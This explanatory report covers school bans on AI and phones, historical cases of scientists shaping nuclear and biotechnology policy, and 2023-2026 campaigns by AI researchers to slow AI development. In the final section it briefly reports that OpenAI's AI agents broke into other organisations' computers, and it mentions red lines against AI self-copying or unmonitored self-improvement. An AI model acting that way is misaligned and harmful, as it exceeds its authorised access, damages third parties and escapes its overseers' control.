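Critics of New York's policy disagree about what is missing. In The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC*, Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay says a year isn't nearly long enough to evaluate the technology and that companies should have to show their products are safe and effective. The head of the city's teachers' union wants to know how the city will demand safeguards in the products it buys. The city will learn little from the policy unless somebody measures its effects. It could, for instance, compare pupils just above and below the eighth-grade cut-off, or choose at random among high schools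 that want to join a pilot.

The new bans can also stop schools from adopting AI, which is easier than stopping children from using it. In 2023 the cities were blocking a website that pupils had found for themselves. By 2026 schools were also buying educational software with generative AI built into it, which a district can keep out of classrooms by not buying it. A customer as large as New York might even persuade companies to sell a version without AI.

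Norway banned generative AI in its primary schools in June 2026, three months before New York. A 2025 Italian law instead requires children under 14 to have a parent's consent before they use AI, at home as well as at school. The law covers more than a school ban does, but it works only if companies check children's ages and parents take the decision seriously. The EU's AI Act doesn't help here because, as Stan points out, it regulates software that schools use to grade pupils but not the chatbots pupils use for homework.

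### What can a school ban reach?

Most older pupils can get AI without their school's help. Antena 3's *Jumătate dintre liceeni își fac temele cu AI* reports on an online survey of 3,033 Romanian high-school students in September 2026, in which 98% said they used AI and half admitted using it to do their homework. Students who like AI may have been more willing to answer, but Estonia's figures were almost as high before its schools acted. Younger children use AI less, but Kivi cites preliminary research in which about two-thirds of Estonians aged 9 to 16 had used it.

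Phones are the closest comparison, because many schools have banned them and researchers have had time to study the results. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use, and social media use* (Goodyear et al., 2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English secondary schools. Pupils at schools with strict rules spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, but over the whole day they used them about as much as other pupils, and their mental wellbeing was no better. Pupils seem to have partly made up for the lost time after school, although schools chose their own rules, so stricter schools may have started with pupils who used phones more.

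A ban can still help if the harm happens in class. *Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance* (Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen, 2025) reports a randomised trial with about 17,000 students at Indian colleges. Requiring students to hand in their phones before class raised their marks by 0.086 standard deviations, with larger gains for weaker students. Studies of schools are less consistent. *Ill Communication* (Beland and Murphy, 2016) found that test scores rose after English schools banned phones, mostly among low achievers, but a Swedish study four years later found no such gain. In Florida, Figlio and Özek (2025) found that scores improved in the second year of a ban, after suspensions had risen sharply in the first.

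Schools can prevent much of the distraction phones cause in lessons by banning them. But some of the harm from AI happens at home, when pupils let a chatbot do their homework, and a school ban on AI should do less to prevent that. It may work better at stopping pupils from relying on AI in lessons, or for six-year-olds, who are less likely to look for a chatbot at home if their school never shows them one.

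Australia has tried to restrict children's use of social media at home. Since December 2025, large social media companies have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. The regulator announced in January 2026 that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so this was a large change in access, even if many of the accounts were duplicates or inactive.

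The number of accounts doesn't show how much less time children spend on social media, because they can open another account with a false age, borrow an older sibling's or watch videos without logging in. But the law surely did more than the companies' previous minimum age of 13. In 2024, when that limit was barely enforced, about four in five Australians aged 8 to 12 were using social media or messaging services. Making companies responsible for enforcing the limit seems to matter more than the minimum age itself.

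A similar law for AI would be harder to enforce, because there are many chatbots and some people run them on their own computers. Adults in Italy adapted quickly when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about a month in 2023, after the data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around the block increased. Programmers are unusually good at getting around blocks, and most young children would find it harder.

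### Which measures changed what pupils did?

Access is easy to count, so ministries and companies tend to report it. Evidence on use is patchier:

| Measure | Effect on access | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| One Laptop per Child, Peru | Many more computers | Pupils used computers much more |
| AI Leap, students | A new tutor for nearly all upper-secondary schools | A minority use the tutor; its effect on their other AI use is unknown |
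| AI Leap, teachers | Premium chatbots and training | Nearly all use AI, though many would have anyway |
| South Korea's AI textbooks | Available in about 30% of schools | Very little |
| First American chatbot bans | Blocked on school networks for some months | Probably little change at home |
| School phone bans | No phones in lessons | Less use at school, about the same over the whole day |
| Australia's minimum age | About 4.7 million accounts removed or restricted | Unclear from the number of accounts |

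The 2026 bans in New York, Los Angeles and Norway are too new to include.

Schools can also change how pupils use AI without controlling their devices, by deciding which work counts towards a mark. If pupils have to write an essay in class or explain it aloud, they gain much less by having a chatbot write it at home. This takes lesson time, and it would be a pity if pupils no longer had a fortnight to work on something long. In Estonia, nearly every teacher in the survey used AI, but only 31% had changed how they assess students.

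## When have scientists changed what governments did with a technology?

Scientists have changed what governments did with a technology several times, but rarely when a government thought the change would weaken it against a rival. American physicists helped end the army's control of nuclear research, and molecular biologists drafted most of the first safety rules for genetic engineering. The same generation of physicists failed to prevent the bombing of Hiroshima, the nuclear arms race or the hydrogen bomb. Chehadé cites Pugwash and the Asilomar conference as evidence that scientists can set guardrails for AI, so it matters how much the two influenced governments.

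### When should experts matter?

Political scientists call influential groups of experts epistemic communities. Haas (1992) defines them in *Introduction* as groups whose members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want adopted. Lobbyists can also share a goal, but Haas expects an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermines its beliefs about causes.

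Haas thinks experts matter most when politicians are unsure what is in their own interest. Ozone is one of his main examples. A politician deciding on a tariff knows which voters and allies will object, but one who has just heard that refrigerants may be destroying the ozone layer doesn't, and has to ask someone. Governments are more likely to ask experts during a crisis, and the answers affect which options they consider. If the experts then get jobs in ministries and international organisations, their influence can outlast the crisis.

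Haas also accepts that power limits what experts can achieve, and his contributors disagree about why leaders listen to experts. Some think leaders defer to anyone who can give credible technical advice, while others think they defer only to advice that helps them do what they already wanted. This is hard to settle because a president whom scientists persuaded may leave the same documents as one who used them to justify a decision he had already made. Haas's contributors try to tell the difference by comparing the same officials over time, and by comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they weren't.

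Later researchers have made few broader comparisons. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most of them studied groups of scientists, one case at a time. The atomic scientists offer a useful comparison because many of the same people won one campaign and lost several others within five years.

### The Franck Report

Physicists tried to limit the spread of research on nuclear fission before anyone had built an atomic bomb. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to New York, asked his colleagues to stop publishing their findings. When some refused, he proposed that journals record the date of each paper but delay printing the sensitive ones. The historians of science Aidinoff and Kaiser write in *We've Been Here Before* that the scheme was hard to carry out because nobody could enforce it. It also backfired when the Soviet physicist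 Igor Kurchatov noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from an American journal, concluded that the subject was important, and pressed his government harder to take it seriously.

By June 1945 the atomic bomb was nearly ready. Many of the scientists had joined the project because of Germany, which had now surrendered. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory asked the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed first demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then use the bomb on Japan if other countries and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

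The Franck Report argued against a surprise atomic attack whether or not nations could agree to control nuclear weapons. An attack would destroy the trust that an agreement required. Without an agreement, an arms race would begin as soon as the bomb was revealed, so the United States should keep it secret for longer and increase its lead. The report estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

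The report barely reached the people making the decision. Franck took it to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum. The physicist Arthur Compton attached a note criticising the report for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. Stimson's advisory group, the Interim Committee, had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report, later recalled feeling that he and his colleagues were surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

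Officials could also find eminent scientists who disagreed with Franck. The Interim Committee had a scientific panel made up of Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), the panel told the committee that scientists' proposals ranged from a demonstration to immediate military use, and that its members saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb created. Five days later the committee sided with the panel (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*).

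A unanimous report would probably have failed too. The government was at war, had spent about $2 billion on the bomb and was planning an invasion of Japan. Better access to officials might have got Franck a hearing, but he was asking them to change their plan only eight weeks before the attack.

### How physicists helped to beat the army

The scientists had much more success that autumn. In October 1945 President Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped to write. The bill would have created a commission to control atomic energy, allowed military officers to hold powerful posts on it, and punished security breaches with up to ten years in prison. Representative Andrew May allowed only one day of hearings, and most of the witnesses supported the bill.

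Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington to lobby against the May-Johnson bill. They set up the Federation of Atomic Scientists, with a small office and one secretary, gave interviews and explained nuclear physics to members of Congress. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how trade unions, farmers and the League of Women Voters joined them. Representative Andrew May, the bill's sponsor, agreed to another day of hearings, Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a new bill that put civilians in charge of atomic energy. Truman signed it in August 1946.

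The army's bill faced other obstacles besides the scientists. Senator Arthur Vandenberg held it up with a parliamentary manoeuvre, and many Americans were tired of military control after four years of war. Still, the sequence of events suggests that the scientists made a difference. The House had seemed ready to rush the bill through before they protested, and Truman's own adviser raised objections similar to theirs, such as the bill's neglect of peaceful research. The Federation's claim in *Our History* that it was "instrumental" in passing the act is self-serving but probably true.

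The younger scientists won even though some of their most famous colleagues disagreed with them. Atomic Archive notes that Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence all considered the May-Johnson bill acceptable. In June, disagreement among scientists had allowed officials to choose the advice they preferred. By autumn, Congress was debating in public and the younger scientists had allies with votes, so they could bypass their famous colleagues.

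The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was a limited victory for the scientists. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, late amendments added heavy punishments for revealing nuclear secrets. The law also classified whole categories of nuclear information from the moment of discovery. The civilian commission kept almost all the bombs under Truman, but the armed forces held nearly all of them from the Eisenhower years. The act changed who ran the nuclear programme but did not limit it. The United States had about 300 warheads by 1950 and more than 18,000 by 1960.

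Aidinoff and Kaiser recount that the FBI and the House Un-American Activities Committee soon pursued the Federation's members with leaks and accusations of communist sympathies. The secrecy rules made this easier, since officials could cite national security to deny the members' lawyers access to evidence.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Many of these scientists wanted international control of atomic energy most of all. In early 1946 they came close to making it American policy. A government committee published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed that an international authority control the dangerous stages of nuclear work and leave safer uses to individual countries.

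Oppenheimer wrote most of the plan for international control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that most of the others working on it knew little about the subject, so he taught them. This closely matches Haas's description of officials who face a new problem after a shock and hand much of it to an expert. But Oppenheimer also persuaded them to rely on "denaturing", adding another isotope to nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this wouldn't work reliably.

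Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto them. The scientists disliked his appointment but couldn't do much about it, because they weren't in Truman's inner circle, which made the decision. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

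Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it, so it can't be blamed on Baruch's changes alone. Soviet records support them. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* says Stalin began a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union in the talks, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The scientists had put international control on the US government's agenda, but they had no influence over the Soviet government, which also had to agree.

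### Overruled on the hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to rush to develop a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. The physicists seemed to have the advantages they had lacked in 1945, since the committee was official, Oppenheimer chaired it, and nobody had built the weapon yet. According to Atomic Archive's *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb*, no member would endorse a high-priority programme.

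The six members in the majority thought the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb, because the danger to humanity would "wholly outweigh any military advantage" (Milestone Documents, *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*). Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to renounce the weapon with it. Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead.

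The committee was united, but other physicists, including Edward Teller and Lawrence, lobbied hard for the bomb, as did military leaders and members of Congress. The Soviet test had also made restraint look more dangerous. The committee's scientists had enough access to present their case, but they couldn't persuade the president to accept the risk that only Stalin would have a hydrogen bomb.

That risk may have been smaller than Truman thought. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of America's two nuclear weapons laboratories, argues in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee's advice was basically correct. He says that even if the Soviet Union had built the weapon first, America's large stock of atomic bombs would have let it retaliate adequately while it caught up. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would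 have treated American restraint as a trick or a weakness. If he was right, restraint probably wouldn't have prevented an arms race, but that doesn't refute York, whose argument allows for a Soviet bomb.

### Did Pugwash help to end nuclear tests?

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell published a manifesto signed by eleven people, including Albert Einstein, who had died that April. It asked governments to recognise that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully. The manifesto didn't propose a particular treaty, and its most concrete result was the first Pugwash conference two years later. At that conference and later ones, scientists who advised the American and Soviet governments could try out ideas in private without committing anyone to them.

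In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Scientists had helped to make radioactive fallout a public concern. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The physicist Edward Teller and others argued for testing, so governments could choose which experts to listen to.

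Pugwash's own contribution is best documented in the negotiations over detecting underground tests. At its 1962 conference in London, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed, automatic earthquake detectors, which wouldn't require foreign staff. Nikita Khrushchev accepted the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But the two governments couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow in addition to the detectors, so they left underground tests out of the test ban treaty.

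The governments also had their own reasons for signing. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, they hoped a treaty would hinder new nuclear powers, and they could keep testing weapons underground. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The ban greatly reduced fallout, but it mainly moved testing underground.

The case for scientists' influence is stronger for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. The treaty rested on the counterintuitive idea that building a defence can leave both sides less secure, because the rival can respond by adding more missiles, often for less money. American scientists put this argument to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and in smaller meetings from 1964. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still insisted to American leaders that defence was moral and attack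 was the problem, but his government signed the treaty five years later.

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argues that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the shared idea of nuclear arms control, even though it was an alliance of several factions. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives weight to contacts between American and Soviet scientists. But Soviet interests changed during the same years. The missile defense system around Moscow was expensive and unimpressive, while the US Senate narrowly approved a new American system in 1969. A treaty would stop the Americans from exploiting their better technology.

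The scientists probably supplied an argument that Soviet leaders had little use for in 1964 but found convenient by 1972. This influence was modest but useful, because without it the leaders might have had to work out the idea themselves, or might have kept building missile defenses. It lasted only while it suited both sides, and the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

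### How a research funder enforced Asilomar

Molecular biologists had an advantage over the physicists because a single government agency paid for much of their work. In the early 1970s they learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that these experiments, done in ordinary city laboratories, could create bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to pause certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risks, and most complied.

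In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They recommended extending the pause for a time and then matching safety precautions to the danger of each experiment. Harmless work could go ahead on an ordinary bench, while riskier work would need sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its guidelines of June 1976 on these recommendations.

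The guidelines had force because NIH made its grants conditional on them. A scientist who wanted a grant had to show that the laboratory met the required standard, and a local committee had to check it. If the scientist broke the rules, NIH could withdraw the grant, as it did with Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 1980 treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without approval. Withdrawing a grant can be easier than enforcing a norm among colleagues, which requires somebody to shun a friend.

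Companies that didn't take the money did not have to follow the guidelines, though many did. In 1977, Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone. None passed, partly because scientists who had supported the pause lobbied against them.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, regulated the research without waiting for Congress. On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor held a public hearing and threatened to ban the research. A review board of residents then met twice a week through the autumn to hear scientists explain their experiments and argue over safety. In February 1977 the city council passed an ordinance that went further than the federal rules, requiring regular inspections and a local biohazards committee. Aidinoff and Kaiser stress that similar groups met in half a dozen other cities and that none simply adopted the scientists' recommendations.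 They conclude from this and their other cases that scientists never governed a technology alone.

Cambridge later became one of the world's leading centres for biotechnology. Aidinoff and Kaiser think the long public debate helped by building trust and giving researchers clear rules. Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies anyway, so the city's success shows only that strict rules didn't drive the industry away.

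This restraint was fairly easy because the pause was short, the biologists wanted to resume their work, and they would have been the first people in danger. Lawyers at Asilomar also warned them that they could be sued if something escaped. As experiments turned out safer than people had feared, NIH began relaxing the rules in 1979. Collingridge would have approved of the decision, since it required little sacrifice and was easy to correct.

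### What Asilomar left out

The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety and didn't try to settle whether anyone should alter human genes, who would own the results, or how to prevent biological weapons. *CRISPR Democracy* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2015) argues that this choice already decided a political question, because it made biologists the natural people to ask.

The narrow agenda of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA probably made agreement possible in three and a half days. But the omission of weapons looks much worse now. Soviet scientists attended while their government was starting a huge secret programme to use the same techniques for biological warfare, and NIH could not stop that programme by withholding grants.

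### The babies in Shenzhen

Forty years later, biologists tried to repeat Asilomar with heritable genome editing, which means changing an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting child can pass on. CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise editing tool, had made this look feasible. In 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, joined a call to discourage anyone from trying it. An international summit that December declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed until the procedure was safe and there was "broad societal consensus".

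In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. The experiment had little medical justification, because doctors can already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. Several American scientists had known about his plans, but none of them stopped him.

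The earlier campaign had produced a strong norm with weak enforcement. China's guidelines already forbade implanting edited embryos, as He Jiankui had done, but set no clear penalty. Investigators in Guangdong said he had raised his own money and forged an ethical review, so he had avoided two of the controls that made the NIH system work. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime from March 2021, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

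He Jiankui's experiment seems to have done more to change Chinese law than the scientists' statements had. This fits Haas's claim that governments turn to experts after a shock, though Chinese officials also had to deal with a national embarrassment. The scientists disagreed about the next step. In 2019 eighteen researchers, including Berg and the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier, called on governments to adopt a moratorium of perhaps five years. Others preferred to define the conditions under which doctors might eventually proceed.

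*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions. None expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has blocked it indirectly since late 2015 by repeatedly attaching a condition to the Food and Drug Administration's budget that prevents the agency from considering applications for trials of the procedure. Unlike the NIH guidelines, this condition also binds private companies.

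Companies are now testing the norm. In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, were working on embryo editing, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. Both said they would establish safety first. That May, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. No births from edited embryos have been confirmed since He's experiment, but the norm may not be the only reason. Editing embryos is still risky, and most couples who carry a genetic disease can have healthy children by screening embryos instead. The norm will be harder to maintain if editing becomes safe.

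### A warning about mirror life

Most of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants while evading their immune systems, which recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Viruses and other natural predators might not be able to attack it either.

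The scientists recommended that nobody create a mirror cell unless new evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders not support work toward that goal. They did not want to restrict research on individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful in longer-lasting drugs. They thought a whole mirror cell was at least a decade away and would be expensive to build.

The warning was unusually credible because some of the people giving it had something to lose. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that goal. She changed her policy when her beliefs about the danger changed, as in Haas's definition.

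Scientists discussed the proposal in 2025 at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar and at conferences in Paris and Manchester, while UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The main disagreement was about where to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, would be very useful for producing mirror drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Rabinowitch had co-founded after the war, included mirror life among the threats behind its Doomsday Clock and complained that governments still had no plan for it.

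An early sign of success would be funders adding the restriction on mirror bacteria to their grant conditions, as NIH did for recombinant DNA within about two years of the first letter on it. The absence of mirror bacteria isn't evidence of success yet, because nobody could have made them by now.

### What separates the successes from the failures?

| Episode | Timing | Were scientists united? | Access to officials | Rival states' interests | Result |
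|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report | Eight weeks before use | No | Poor | Country at war | Ignored |
| Civilian control | Before Congress decided | No | Good in Congress | Minor | Mostly won |
| Baruch Plan | Before a second country had the bomb | Mostly | Good, then poor | Strongly opposed | Failed |
| Hydrogen bomb | Before anyone had built one | Only on the committee | Excellent | Strongly opposed | Overruled |
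| Test ban | After hundreds of tests | No | Good | Partly shared | Partial ban |
| ABM Treaty | Early in deployment | No | Good | Shared by 1972 | Limits for 30 years |
| Recombinant DNA | Soon after the first experiments | Mostly | Excellent | Hidden | Rules adopted |
| Heritable editing | Before the first birth | On a pause, mostly | Good | Minor | Widely banned, one known breach |
| Mirror life | At least a decade ahead | Mostly | Growing | None known | Undecided |

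Of the factors in the table, rival states' interests best distinguish the successes from the failures. Agreement among scientists helped less than one might expect. Physicists helped defeat the May-Johnson bill even though they were divided over it, while the General Advisory Committee was overruled on the hydrogen bomb despite its members' agreement. The committee failed even though it gave its advice early, but the Franck Report came so late that it was almost certain to fail.

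Nine famous episodes are too few to measure how much each factor matters, especially as several involve the same people and the same weapon. Some of the factors also occur together. Rivalry can reduce both scientists' unity and their access, because a government that fears a rival will listen less to scientists who advise restraint and will look for others who don't.

Control of funding worked best when one public body paid for most of the research. It couldn't stop He Jiankui or the start-up that released sulphur balloons over Mexico. Scientists held back publications on geoengineering for decades, almost entirely on their own. This comes closest to an exception to Aidinoff and Kaiser's conclusion, but the scientists restrained only their own profession.

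Scientists may also influence one use of a technology but not another. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a shorter version of Aidinoff and Kaiser's essay published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how American courts largely kept out the lie detector from the 1920s because judges had to consider whether scientists accepted it, and scientists didn't. Employers had no such requirement, and by 1983 they were giving more than a million tests a year. Private employers mostly stopped only after Congress restricted the practice in 1988.

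## What have the campaigns by AI researchers and laboratory staff achieved?

By December 2026 the campaigns had helped to make slowing AI down a respectable subject for companies and governments to discuss, but no government had agreed to a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their training that year. OpenAI did so after its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' computers, so it might have acted without any petition. Researchers and staff can claim more credit for a Californian law that makes AI companies more transparent but doesn't slow them down.

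The best-known campaigns asked for quite different things:

| Campaign | Who signed | Demand | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk; eventually over 30,000 people | AI companies should stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, or governments should make them | No company had agreed |
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | That reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Governments had discussed the risk at several summits |
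| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from October 2023 | Senior Chinese and Western scientists | Governments and developers should rule out the most dangerous AI behaviour | No international ban |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Over 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or Turing Awards | Governments should agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 | No sign of an agreement |
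| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry; eventually over 100,000 people | A ban on developing AI that far surpasses people, until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | No ban |
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Participants in an assembly of Nobel laureates | Governments, companies and international organisations should make a coordinated slowdown possible | No coordinated slowdown |
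| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,171 employees of AI companies at first, later 1,386 | The US government should support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development | Talks with China, but no limits on pace |

### Bigger demands, fewer insiders

In general, the more a campaign asked for, the fewer heads of AI companies signed it. Three of them signed the extinction-risk statement, which asked for no specific action, but did not sign the pause letter or the call to ban superintelligence. Musk is an exception because he signed the pause letter, though he founded a new AI company the same year.

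The pause letter did not bring about the six-month pause it called for. Google was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, during those months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that his company wasn't training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter, so he probably had other reasons to wait. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

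The extinction-risk statement seems to have had more influence, perhaps because it was a single sentence and easy to quote. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, read it out in a speech a week before he hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. But Sunak had already announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April, and he had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement appeared. The statement probably helped him justify a policy he was already moving towards.

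### Red lines without a treaty

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western scientists together, much as Pugwash did with nuclear physicists. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines", meaning things developers should never let an AI system do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Two months later, leading AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define the level at which they would consider a risk intolerable. The scientists' proposal may not have prompted this promise, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already published thresholds of this kind in 2023.

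The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asked governments to reach an international agreement on limits on AI. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the call, but the companies' chief executives did not. The article predicted little concrete action, largely because the American government opposed international rules.

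The organisers wanted limits to be in force and robustly enforced by the end of 2026, but the steps they planned would have produced at most a UN resolution or a statement by ministers inviting countries to start negotiating. They left the choice of particular red lines to scientists and diplomats. By mid-2026 they had held six workshops in five countries and spoken to diplomats from more than twenty. They say the same six dangers came up every time, including cyberattacks, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction.

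Agreeing on what to worry about is useful, but it is far from an enforced agreement. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders still complained that they had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

### A law in California

Campaigners had more success with a smaller demand in one American state. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies not to punish staff who warn the public about risks. That September, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign a safety bill, SB 1047, but he vetoed it.

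Newsom then asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, what the state should do instead. Their June 2025 report recommended protecting whistleblowers, making companies more open about safety and having them report serious incidents. All three ideas are in SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later. New York passed a similar law that December.

The overlap is good evidence that the experts helped to shape the law. The demand for it already existed, since State Senator Scott Wiener had written the earlier bill and wanted to try again. The experts gave Newsom a version he was willing to sign, partly because it required less of the companies.

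### A request for brakes

At the end of July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They believed their companies might be close to automating AI research, so AI could soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools to slow down together.

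The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this let people sign whether or not they believed the time had come. The signatories disagree about slowing down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants to slow what he calls a "deadly race". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. In a later copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.

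The letter had some support from management. A chief executive signed it, and Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing AI development. The letter was therefore partly a request from the companies to the government.

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026), from the same month, goes a little further. It opposes letting AI improve itself without human involvement unless people can monitor the process and stop it. It also calls for education in critical thinking and AI literacy. But it sets no deadline for slowing AI down and doesn't name anyone to organise the slowdown.

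### What companies and governments did that autumn

On 12 September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. He proposed that they give outside evaluators the same access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the proposal on evaluators and has since begun working with them. Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, a pause it says had "a real competitive cost".

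The American government accepted some of the concern about safety but not the case for slowing down. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two countries agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. Amodei praised the channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The channel might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country develops.

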